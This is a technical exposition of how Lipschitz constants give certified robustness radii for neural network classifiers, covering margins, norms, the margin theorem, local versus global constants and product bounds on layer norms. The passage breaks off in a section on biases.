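# Certifying neural network robustness with Lipschitz constants, and how gradient masking misleads the estimates

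## Adversarial perturbations, gradients and Lipschitz constants

Robustness certification is a branch of machine learning research that studies how far an input to a neural network must move before the network's prediction changes. One of its main tools is the Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a network has a small Lipschitz constant and picks one class with a wide lead over the others, a tiny change to the input cannot change the prediction. But exact constants are hard to compute for large networks, and an estimate that is too low overstates how far the input can safely move.

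### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. Its prediction is the class $c$ with the highest score. The margin against a competing class $j$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

If a network gives a picture scores of 7.0 for "cat" and 5.5 for "dog", the margin of cat over dog is 1.5. The prediction stays "cat" as long as cat's margin over every other class is positive.

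An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen so that the model's predictions at $x$ and $x + \delta$ differ. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of these perturbations to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated them as a security problem and evaded classifiers at test time, while Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers.

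These perturbations are troublesome because random testing rarely finds them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reduced accuracy on images of handwritten digits to zero with perturbations whose root-mean-square size was about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

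To call a perturbation "small" one needs a way to measure it, and the usual choices are two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm measures straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In an image with 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1 and $\ell_2$ size 2.8, while shifting a single pixel by 1 has size 1 in both. A robustness radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is stated.

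Each norm also has a dual norm, which the link between distances and gradients requires. The dual norm of a vector $z$ is the most that a linear function with slopes $z$ can rise when the input moves a distance of 1:

$$\|z\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} z \cdot \delta.$$

For slopes $z = (3, -4)$, an $\ell_2$ step of length 1 gains at most 5, the $\ell_2$ norm of $z$. An $\ell_\infty$ step of length 1 can change both coordinates by 1, so it gains at most $3 + 4 = 7$, the $\ell_1$ norm of $z$. This illustrates that the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual and that the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$.

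### Attacks bound the minimum from above, proofs from below

The minimum adversarial perturbation at $x$ is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to $x$ that alters the prediction. Some papers call it the minimum adversarial distortion or the robust radius.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as the optimization problem of finding the smallest $\delta$ in the $\ell_2$ norm such that the network assigns a chosen wrong class to $x + \delta$ and every pixel stays in its valid range. They solved it only approximately, because a network's scores are not a convex function of the input and an optimizer can stop at a perturbation that is not the smallest. Most later attacks also follow gradients and have the same limitation. If an attack finds an adversarial perturbation of size 2, the minimum is at most 2, but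 it could be 1.9 or 0.01.

A weak attack therefore makes a network look stronger than it is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high accuracy under a standard set of attacks may reflect either a strong defense or a poor search, and that the two cases cannot be distinguished from the score alone. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks by "optimality", a score for how close an attack comes to the best results that all of the attacks achieve together. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. The two versions were nominally the same algorithm but differed in the kind of details that users seldom check, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Running many attacks and keeping the smallest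 perturbation helps, and Scionis and colleagues build their evaluation on this idea, but the result is still an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would fool the network.

Security requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, because a defender has to rule out every one below some size, including those that only a future attack would find. Brau and colleagues describe how, since the early work, researchers have repeatedly proposed defenses and shown that they withstand the known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, similarly objected to using attack results to measure robustness, since the results depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the network.

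Both kinds of bound fit on one line, which runs from no perturbation at all on the left to large perturbations on the right:

```
0 ========= r ------------- m ------------------- a --------->
```

Here $m$ is the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation, $a$ is the size of a perturbation that an attack has found, and $r$ is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. The prediction also cannot change between $r$ and $m$, but the proof does not cover that range. If $r = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, we know only that $m$ lies between 0.5 and 2.

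A method is sound if it never reports a radius larger than $m$, and a bound is tight if it is close to $m$. A method that always reports zero is sound but useless. Achieving both soundness and tightness is hard. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), no polynomial-time verification algorithm can guarantee a radius within a constant fraction of the true minimum unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

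Because $m$ is usually infeasible to compute, researchers judge tightness by the gap between $r$ and $a$. In the experiments of *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the certified radii for networks trained normally or adversarially on handwritten digits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the perturbations an attack found. Part of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller adversarial perturbations.

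The same comparison gives a partial check on soundness. If $r$ exceeds $a$ at any input, the claimed radius is wrong there, because an adversarial perturbation exists inside it. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared the two distances on 82 samples and found $a < r$ on 2 of them. Even if the test had found no violations, the radii could still be much too large, because a poor attack can make $a$ much larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial perturbation.

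For one kind of classifier the whole problem has an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes predicts according to the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, and its $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2},$$

a radius that *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses as its basic example. With $w = (3, 4)$ and a score of 10, the distance is $10/5 = 2$. The shortest route to the boundary runs along $w$, so an attack can find it directly and $r$, $m$ and $a$ coincide.

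Brau and colleagues use the linear case to distinguish robustness from certifiability. A linear classifier can always be certified, but the certified distances are tiny if its scores are close to zero. A large network, by contrast, may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. They add that a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at $x$ can have a large certified radius and will be wrong everywhere within that radius.

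### The largest gradient in a region

In the linear formula, $w$ is the gradient of the score, the vector of its slopes with respect to each input coordinate, so the distance is the score divided by the size of the gradient. A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so a similar formula for a network uses the Lipschitz constant, a single number at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere between the input and the boundary.

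For a function $h$ with a single output, such as a margin, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|h(x) - h(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs $x$ and $y$. It depends on the norm. The global constant covers every pair of inputs in the function's domain. The local constant covers only pairs inside some region, typically a ball of radius $R$ around one input. Since every pair in the ball is also a pair in the whole domain, the local constant can never exceed the global one, and it is often much smaller.

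The function $h(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 3 shows how the Lipschitz constant relates to the gradient. For any two distinct points $x$ and $y$ in the interval, $|y^2 - x^2| = (x + y)\,|y - x|$, so the ratio of output change to input change is $x + y$. This ratio never exceeds 6 but gets arbitrarily close to it as both points approach 3, so the Lipschitz constant is $L = 6$. The derivative, $2x$, also has a maximum of 6 on this interval. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant and the maximum derivative are both 2. On the entire real line, $h$ has no finite Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit.

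For any differentiable function $h$ on an interval, the Lipschitz constant $L$ equals the largest $|h'|$. By the mean value theorem, between any $x$ and $y$ there is a point $z$ where $h(y) - h(x) = h'(z)(y - x)$, so the ratio $|h(y) - h(x)|/|y - x|$ cannot exceed the largest $|h'|$. Conversely, $|h'(x)|$ is the limit of these ratios as $y$ approaches $x$, so $L$ cannot be smaller than $|h'|$ anywhere.

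With many input coordinates the same argument runs along the straight line from $x$ to $y$. The most that $h$ can change per unit of distance is then the dual norm of its gradient, which gives

$$L = \sup_{x \in S} \|\nabla h(x)\|_*$$

for a region $S$, where "sup" means the least upper bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the $\ell_2$ version and note the condition behind it: $S$ has to be convex, so that the line between two of its points never leaves it. Balls are convex, so the formula applies to local constants. For perturbations measured in $\ell_\infty$, one takes the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

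A certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, so a lower bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation requires an upper bound on $L$. A gradient measured at one point gives only a lower bound on $L$, and so does the largest of a million measured gradients, because the function may be steeper between the samples. Overestimating $L$ is safe, but it makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. Luo and colleagues found an example in the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many older networks use. Earlier literature had listed its Lipschitz constant as 1, but the exact value is 1/4.

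### Why ReLU networks are piecewise linear

Much of the work on certification concerns networks built from the activation function ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 0 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network repeatedly multiplies its current values by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants, and applies ReLU to each result.

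At a given input, every ReLU unit is either on (slope 1) or off (slope 0), and the list of these states is the activation pattern. Take a network with one hidden layer. As long as the pattern does not change, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros, and the network computes

$$f(x) = W_2\, D\, (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

a linear function plus a constant. When the input crosses to where a unit switches on or off, $D$ changes and a different linear function takes over. Deeper networks behave in the same way, with one diagonal matrix per layer. The input space therefore splits into regions with flat-sided boundaries, the gradient is constant inside each region, and the Lipschitz constant of a single-output network is the largest gradient norm over all the regions. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ patterns, so checking them one by one quickly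 becomes impossible.

The function $h(x) = \max(0, x) + 3\max(0, x - 2)$ is a ReLU network small enough to check by hand. Its slope is 0 below zero, 1 between 0 and 2, and 4 above 2, so its global Lipschitz constant is 4. Within a distance of 0.5 from $x = 1$, the local constant is 1, and dividing a margin by 1 instead of 4 gives a radius four times as large. Within a distance of 1.5, the local constant is 4 because the ball extends past the kink at 2. The gradient at $x = 1$ is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect this increase.

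A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved a version of the gradient formula that covers these points by assigning each kink the gradients of the smooth points around it and the averages between them. Averaging cannot produce a larger norm, so the kinks never raise the maximum. Software can still compute the wrong gradient at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, written as $2x - \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The programming library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that such failures require an exceptional coincidence among the weights, which occurs only in a set of networks of measure zero.

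### The first Lipschitz analysis of a deep network

Szegedy and colleagues introduced Lipschitz constants to the subject in the same paper that described adversarial perturbations in deep networks. To explain how a change too small to see could greatly change the output, they treated the network as a chain of layers. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together can stretch it by at most $L_1 L_2$. ReLU never stretches a change, so in the $\ell_2$ norm a layer's constant is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

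For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of these bounds is about 793,000, which would let an input change of 0.001 move the output by almost 800. They cautioned that large upper bounds do not show that adversarial perturbations exist, since the true constant may be, and usually is, far smaller than the product. They also noted that small bounds would guarantee that none can appear, and suggested penalizing large layer constants during training.

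## From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

If the predicted class's score is 6 higher than another class's, and this margin can shrink by at most 12 for each unit that the input moves, the input must move at least 0.5 before the two scores can be equal. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used this reasoning to derive robustness guarantees specific to each input. It used the Lipschitz constant of each margin $g_j = f_c - f_j$, called the cross-Lipschitz constant of classes $c$ and $j$, instead of the constants of the separate scores.

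### The margin theorem

Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts at $x$. For every rival class $j$, let $L_j$ be a number at least as large as the cross-Lipschitz constant of $c$ and $j$. Define

$$r = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

Then no perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| < r$ changes the prediction.

The simplest proof, from Weng and colleagues, uses only the definition of a Lipschitz constant. It starts with any $\delta$ shorter than $r$ and any rival class $j$.

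1. By definition, the move from $x$ to $x + \delta$ changes the margin by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$, so $|g_j(x+\delta) - g_j(x)| \le L_j\|\delta\|$.
2. In the worst case the whole change is a loss, which gives $g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|$.
3. Since $\|\delta\| < r \le g_j(x)/L_j$, the loss $L_j\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $g_j(x)$, and the right-hand side is positive.
4. Class $c$ therefore still outscores $j$ at $x + \delta$. The same steps work for every rival, so $c$ still has the highest score.

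If $L_j = 0$, the margin over $j$ never changes and that class sets no limit.

Weng and colleagues illustrate the proof with a double cone. On a graph of the margin along one direction, the cone's edges are two lines through the point $(x, g_j(x))$ with slopes $L_j$ and $-L_j$. The curve must stay between them, so it cannot reach zero before the falling line does, at a distance of $g_j(x)/L_j$. The two scores can tie at exactly that distance, so Luo and colleagues state the result with a strict inequality.

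Hein and Andriushchenko's original proof is longer, but it reveals where the bound loses accuracy. They wrote the change in the margin as an integral of its gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$:

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g_j(x + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt.$$

For class $j$ to catch up, the integral must be at most $-g_j(x)$. A dot product with $\delta$ is never larger in size than $\|\delta\|$ times the dual norm of the other vector (Hölder's inequality), so catching up requires

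$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{g_j(x)}{\int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_* \, dt}.$$

The denominator is the average gradient norm along the route. Nobody knows which route an attacker will take, so Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the average with the local cross-Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient norm in a ball around $x$.

Neither proof uses the true label of $x$, so a certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited certified radius everywhere. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) notes that such constant functions become optimal when training demands an extremely large radius. The paper defines the margin from the true class instead of the predicted one, so a misclassified input has a negative margin and gets no certified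 radius. Certified accuracy also excludes misclassified inputs, since it counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Extending the proof to ReLU networks

Hein and Andriushchenko assumed that every score has a continuous gradient, which is not true of a ReLU network. In their neural network experiments, they used a single hidden layer and a smooth approximation to ReLU.

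Weng and colleagues removed the assumption with one-sided directional derivatives. For a unit vector $d$, this derivative is the slope just ahead of $x$ in the direction $d$:

$$D^+h(x; d) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{h(x + td) - h(x)}{t}.$$

At the kink of $\max(0, x)$, this slope is 1 for a step to the right and 0 for a step to the left, so both one-sided derivatives exist.

Let $L$ be the largest one-sided slope of a ReLU network $h$ in any direction, anywhere in a convex region. The straight line between two points $x$ and $y$ in the region stays inside it and crosses only finitely many kinks, because the network has finitely many activation patterns. Between neighboring kinks, $h$ is differentiable along the line, so by the mean value theorem it changes by at most $L$ times the length of that piece. The lengths add up to $\|x - y\|$, so the total change is at most $L\|x - y\|$. The four-step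 proof uses no other fact about $L$, so the theorem also holds for $h$, without changes.

### A local constant certifies no farther than its ball

With global constants, the radius $r$ needs no further condition. A local constant limits the margin only inside the ball over which someone computed it. The proof compares $x$ with $x + \delta$, so both points have to lie in that ball. If the ball has radius $R$ and $L_j(R)$ is the local constant over it, the certified radius is

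$$r = \min\left\{R,\; \min_{j \ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)}\right\}.$$

Suppose there is one rival, and the margin depends only on the distance from $x$. The margin starts at 2, falls at a rate of 1 for the first 0.5 units and at a rate of 10 after that, and reaches zero at a distance of 0.65. Over a ball of radius 0.5, the local constant is 1, so the quotient is $2/1 = 2$, about three times the true distance to the boundary. The cap reduces it to 0.5, which is a correct certificate. Over a ball of radius 0.6, the local constant is 10, and the certified radius drops to 0.2.

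Every choice of $R$ gives a valid certificate, so Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest certificate. A bigger ball raises the cap but can only increase the constant, and in this example the best choice is $R = 0.5$. In practice one tries several sizes. For example, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports certificates from provable local constants at radii of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Hein and Andriushchenko also point out that the maximum need only cover valid inputs, so if pixels must lie between 0 and 1, a steep region outside that range does not affect the certificate.

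In the same example, using the maximum slope instead of the average gives a smaller radius. The average slope on the way to the boundary is $2/0.65$, or about 3.08, and dividing the margin by it gives exactly 0.65. Dividing by the maximum slope of 10 gives 0.2.

When the slope is the same everywhere, the average equals the maximum and nothing is lost. This is why the bound is exact for linear classifiers with any number of classes. If class $j$ has the score $w_j \cdot x$, the minimum adversarial perturbation has size

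$$\min_{j \neq c} \frac{(w_c - w_j)\cdot x}{\|w_c - w_j\|_*}.$$

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) describes a nonlinear case in which the bound is also exact. The signed distance function of a two-class problem gives each input's $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so its absolute value is both the certified radius and the true distance. However, constructing this function for the most accurate possible classifier would require knowing that classifier's boundary.

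### A constant for each rival or one for all

Consider a network with three classes, A, B and C, whose scores at some input are 7, 4 and 1. It predicts A, and each rival has its own cross-Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm:

| Rival | Score | Margin of A | Cross-Lipschitz constant | Margin divided by constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |

The certified radius is 0.5. C determines it, even though B is the runner-up, because A's lead over C is twice its lead over B but can shrink three times as fast. Checking only the runner-up would give a radius of 0.75, which the Lipschitz constants don't guarantee.

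Many certifiers use the theorem as a yes-or-no test at a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes this test as checking whether $g_j(x) > L_j\varepsilon$ for every rival $j$, which takes milliseconds per input. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the example passes, since $3 > 1.6$ and $6 > 4.8$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ it fails, because A's lead of 6 over C is smaller than the possible loss of 7.2.

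Often the only available constant is one for the whole list of scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues start from a number $L$ that satisfies

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of all scores. Let $a_c$ and $a_j$ be the changes in the scores of the predicted class and a rival. The inequality implies $a_c^2 + a_j^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$, and the margin changes by $a_c - a_j$. The margin suffers most when the two scores share the change equally, with the predicted class losing $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ and the rival gaining the same amount. The total loss is then $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$, so the certified radius is

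$$r = \frac{\min_{j \ne c} g_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Suppose the whole-vector constant of the three-class network is 9. The radius is then $3/(9\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.236. Moving the input that far can change the score vector by at most about 2.12, which is just enough to lower A from 7 to 5.5 and raise B from 4 to 5.5.

The result is less than half the pairwise radius because the formula uses $9\sqrt{2}$, or about 12.7, as the maximum rate at which any margin can shrink. That is close to the true value for C but more than three times the true value for B. Because the formula uses the same constant for all rivals, the runner-up always determines the radius.

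The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to the $\ell_2$ norm. When inputs and scores are both measured in an $\ell_p$ norm, the factor is $2^{1-1/p}$, which Luo et al. and Brau et al. state in equivalent forms. In $\ell_\infty$, each score can change by the full $L\|\delta\|_\infty$, so a margin can shrink by twice that amount and the factor is 2. In $\ell_1$, the absolute changes in all the scores sum to at most $L\|\delta\|_1$, so a margin can shrink by at most that amount and the factor is 1.

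Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a pairwise formula for networks whose last layer is linear. Let $w_i$ be the last layer's weights for class $i$, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ bound the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. The cross-Lipschitz constant of classes $c$ and $j$ is then at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_c - w_j\|_2$.

The pairwise formula helps when two classes rely on similar features. If their weights are $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$, each vector has length at least 10, but their difference has length 1. Most changes in the features raise or lower both scores together and barely change the margin. For a network with only these two classes, the pairwise formula multiplies $L_{\text{sub}}$ by 1, while the whole-vector formula multiplies it by about 20. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly observe, in terms of gradients, that small constants for the separate scores imply a small constant for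 the margin, but not the reverse. In their experiments, local bounds on the margin's constant were up to 8 times smaller than bounds derived from the global constants of the separate scores.

### Overestimates waste robustness and underestimates void the guarantee

Overestimating the constant has very different consequences from underestimating it. Suppose a certifier uses 24 instead of 12 for class C in the example. The reported radius is then $6/24 = 0.25$. This is half of what the correct constants would certify, but the prediction is still stable within 0.25.

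Now suppose the calculation uses a Lipschitz constant of 6 for the margin over C, when the true constant is 12. The distance to C then appears to be $6/6 = 1$, so B sets the limit and the reported radius rises to 0.75. If the margin over C falls at its full rate of 12 in some direction, it reaches zero at a distance of 0.5. At 0.75, the edge of the supposedly safe region, the margin is $-3$ and the network scores C above A.

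The reported radius of 0.75 may still be true, because the margin may not fall that fast near this input. But the proof no longer supports it, because step 1 requires a constant at least as large as the real one. Some underestimates don't change the result. Using 2 instead of 4 for class B would leave the radius at 0.5, since C still sets it. The output doesn't show which of these cases has occurred, so a sound certifier needs an upper bound on every constant it uses.

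Certification requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which affects how to approximate the largest singular value of each weight matrix, a quantity many certifiers need. Murray compares power iteration, which approaches this value from below, with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above and so still gives an upper bound if stopped early. Estimates from sampled gradients can also be too low. Tsuzuku and colleagues excluded approximate local constants from certification for this reason, and Luo and colleagues note that the CLEVER score, which relies on such samples, yields no formal certificate.

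A conservative certified radius can be far smaller than the perturbations that attacks find. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the two on a small convolutional image classifier that they had trained without any control on its Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012 in the $\ell_2$ norm, enough to rule out an attack that changes about nine pixels by one brightness step out of 255. The DeepFool attack found adversarial perturbations with a median size of 0.97, about 80 times as large.

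They then estimated how much of the gap came from each step of the method:

- The upper bound on the global constant was 39.9 times as large as their estimate of the constant itself.
- Using a global constant instead of a local one cost another factor of 1.13.
- A factor of 1.82 remained between the radius from the local constant and the perturbations that DeepFool found.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the constants by taking the largest gradients they could find. The true constants may be larger, so the factor of 39.9 may be too high. Still, the estimates suggest that most of the loss on this network came from a loose upper bound on the constant and little from the theorem.

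### A large constant does not make a network fragile

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for robustness. A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be hard to fool, for two reasons.

First, the constant depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the three-class example by 100 raises the margins to 300 and 600 and the constants to 400 and 1,200, but leaves the radii at 0.75 and 0.5. Béthune and colleagues use this fact to convert a network with a Lipschitz constant $L$ into one with a constant of 1. They divide all its scores by $L$, which doesn't change its decision boundary, accuracy or robustness. *LiST* (2026) connects this to temperature scaling, a common method that divides a network's scores by a number $T$ to make its stated confidence more accurate. Dividing by $T$ also divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$, so adjusting the temperature and adjusting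 the constant are interchangeable.

A margin is equally uninformative without a Lipschitz constant. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a very large margin and a very small training loss at a point where its local Lipschitz constant is arbitrarily large. This is a good reason not to treat confidence as a measure of stability, but it does not show that such a point is easy to attack, because multiplying a robust network's scores by a huge number also produces a large margin, a small loss and a large constant.

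Second, a network may be steep only far from the input being certified. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Suppose a margin on the number line equals 1 to the right of 0.01, equals $-1$ to the left of $-0.01$, and rises linearly in between. Its global constant is 100. At $x = 1$ the boundary is 1 unit away, but the global constant certifies a radius of only $1/100 = 0.01$. The local constant over the ball of radius 0.99 around $x$ is 0, so it certifies a radius of 0.99. A steeper transition would shrink the global certificate further without moving the boundary.

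Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, formalized both this observation and a related one about layers. They were responding to the common argument that large layer norms give a network a large global constant, that this implies large local constants near the data, and that large local constants make predictions easy to change.

They first proved that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, if one unit computes $z = \max(0, Kx)$ and the next computes $\max(0, -Kz)$, the output is always 0, however large $K$ is, because $z$ is never negative.

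Their second result concerns the step from global to local constants. They assume that any two inputs from different classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them never overlap. Under this assumption, for any number $\xi$ there is a neural network that classifies every input correctly under all perturbations up to $\varepsilon$ and has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\xi$. Such a network can be nearly flat inside the balls and arbitrarily steep in the gaps between them. The theorem does not show that ordinary training finds such networks.

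Liang and Huang's CIFAR-10 experiments, on four network architectures, provide weaker evidence. They trained networks with several penalties on layer norms and attacked them with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 1/255, because almost no predictions survived at 4/255 or above. Strong penalties could reduce accuracy under attack, while some moderate ones improved it. For a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, this accuracy was 37.0% without a penalty, 20.0% under the strongest version of one penalty, and 43.2% when they capped the singular values of each layer at 1.5.

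In a separate comparison, networks trained on adversarial perturbations were much more robust than ordinary ones, but their layer norms were similar or larger. This is a good argument against using layer norms to rank networks by robustness. It does not contradict the margin theorem, because the theorem concerns the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and neither comparison measured that ratio.

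Local constants may be a better guide. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares a conventionally trained network with one trained for robustness and finds that provable local constants match how often attacks of the same radius succeed. But two networks are a small sample, and rescaling either network's scores would change its constants without changing how often the attacks succeed.

Liang and Huang also warn that forcing the global constant to be small could reduce accuracy. Their example is the function $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no function with a constant of 1 can fit it well. Béthune and colleagues accept this for regression, where the output values matter, but not for classification, where only the decision boundary does. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, any two-class classifier makes the same predictions as the sign of some function with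 a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also tested a network with this constraint by training it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network learned to reproduce 99.96% of the random labels.

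## Provable upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so certifiers use provable upper bounds instead. The simplest is the product bound, which needs only one number per layer but can exceed the true constant by many orders of magnitude. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, gives much smaller bounds but takes much more computation. Both methods need only limits on the activation function's slope, so they work for tanh, sigmoid and ReLU networks.

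### Multiplying the constants of the layers

Szegedy and colleagues' rule that the constants of successive layers multiply follows from using the definition twice. If $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| \le L_g\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L_g L_f \|x - y\|,$$

so applying $f$ and then $g$ has a constant of at most $L_g L_f$. A layer's bias cancels when we subtract its outputs at two inputs, which leaves $W(x - y)$. The layer's constant in the $\ell_2$ norm is therefore $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. If the activation's slope never exceeds 1 in size, a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$ satisfies

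$$L \le \|W_K\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2.$$

An overestimate of one layer's constant inflates the whole product bound by the same factor. Luo and colleagues correct the sigmoid's constant from 1 to 1/4, which lowers the bound for a network with ten sigmoid layers by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. They also prove that the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. This result covers residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer has constant $L$, the combination has a constant of at most $1 + L$.

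In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that the product bound is exact for a single linear map followed by an activation, for almost all square weight matrices. It becomes loose when a second linear map follows. For two matrices, the product of the norms is exact only if the first maps the vector it stretches most onto the direction the second stretches most. The diagonal matrices with entries $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ both have norm 10, so their product bound is 100. Applied in sequence, they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. According to Kuang and colleagues, earlier experiments found product bounds too large by factors of about 100 to more than $10^{20}$.

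### Dead units, rescaled layers and biases

Kuang and colleagues built small networks to isolate the causes of this looseness. One has the same form as Liang and Huang's pair of ReLU units whose output is always 0. With weights of 1000 and $-1000$, the product bound is one million, but the true constant is 0 because the second unit is a "dead neuron", one that stays off for every input.

The range of values that reach a unit can determine whether it is dead. Suppose $z = 10^6\max(0, 1 - \max(0, y))$, where $y$ comes from an earlier layer. If $y$ stays above 1, then $z$ is constant. If $y$ can fall between 0 and 1, then $z$ changes a million times as fast as $y$ there. A bound that is tight in both cases must account for the range of $y$, and finding that range exactly is NP-hard in general.

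In ReLU networks, the product bound can also change when the function does not. For any $\lambda > 0$, $\max(0, \lambda u) = \lambda\max(0, u)$, so dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ has no effect on the output. The network $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ has a product bound of $\sqrt{2}$, which is also its true constant. Rescaling its first unit with $\lambda = 100$ gives

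$$100\max(0, x_1/100) + \max(0, x_2),$$

which is the same function with a product bound of about 100.

A certifier can use this freedom to search for the scaling with the smallest product bound. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network they had trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had three weight matrices and two hidden layers of 100 units. Its product bound was 26.78, and a standard optimizer reduced this to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

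The search also works for other activations whose slopes are at most 1 in absolute value. At any input, the network's gradient is a product of weight matrices with diagonal matrices of slopes between them. Diagonal matrices commute, so inserting a positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ on one side of a slope matrix and $\Lambda^{-1}$ on the other leaves the product unchanged. Multiplying $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda^{-1}$ into the neighboring weight matrices changes their norms, and the product of the new norms is a valid bound for every $\Lambda$.

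No rescaling can fix the looseness that comes from biases. Consider the two-unit network

$$f(x) = \max(0, x + b_1) - \max(0, x + b_2).$$

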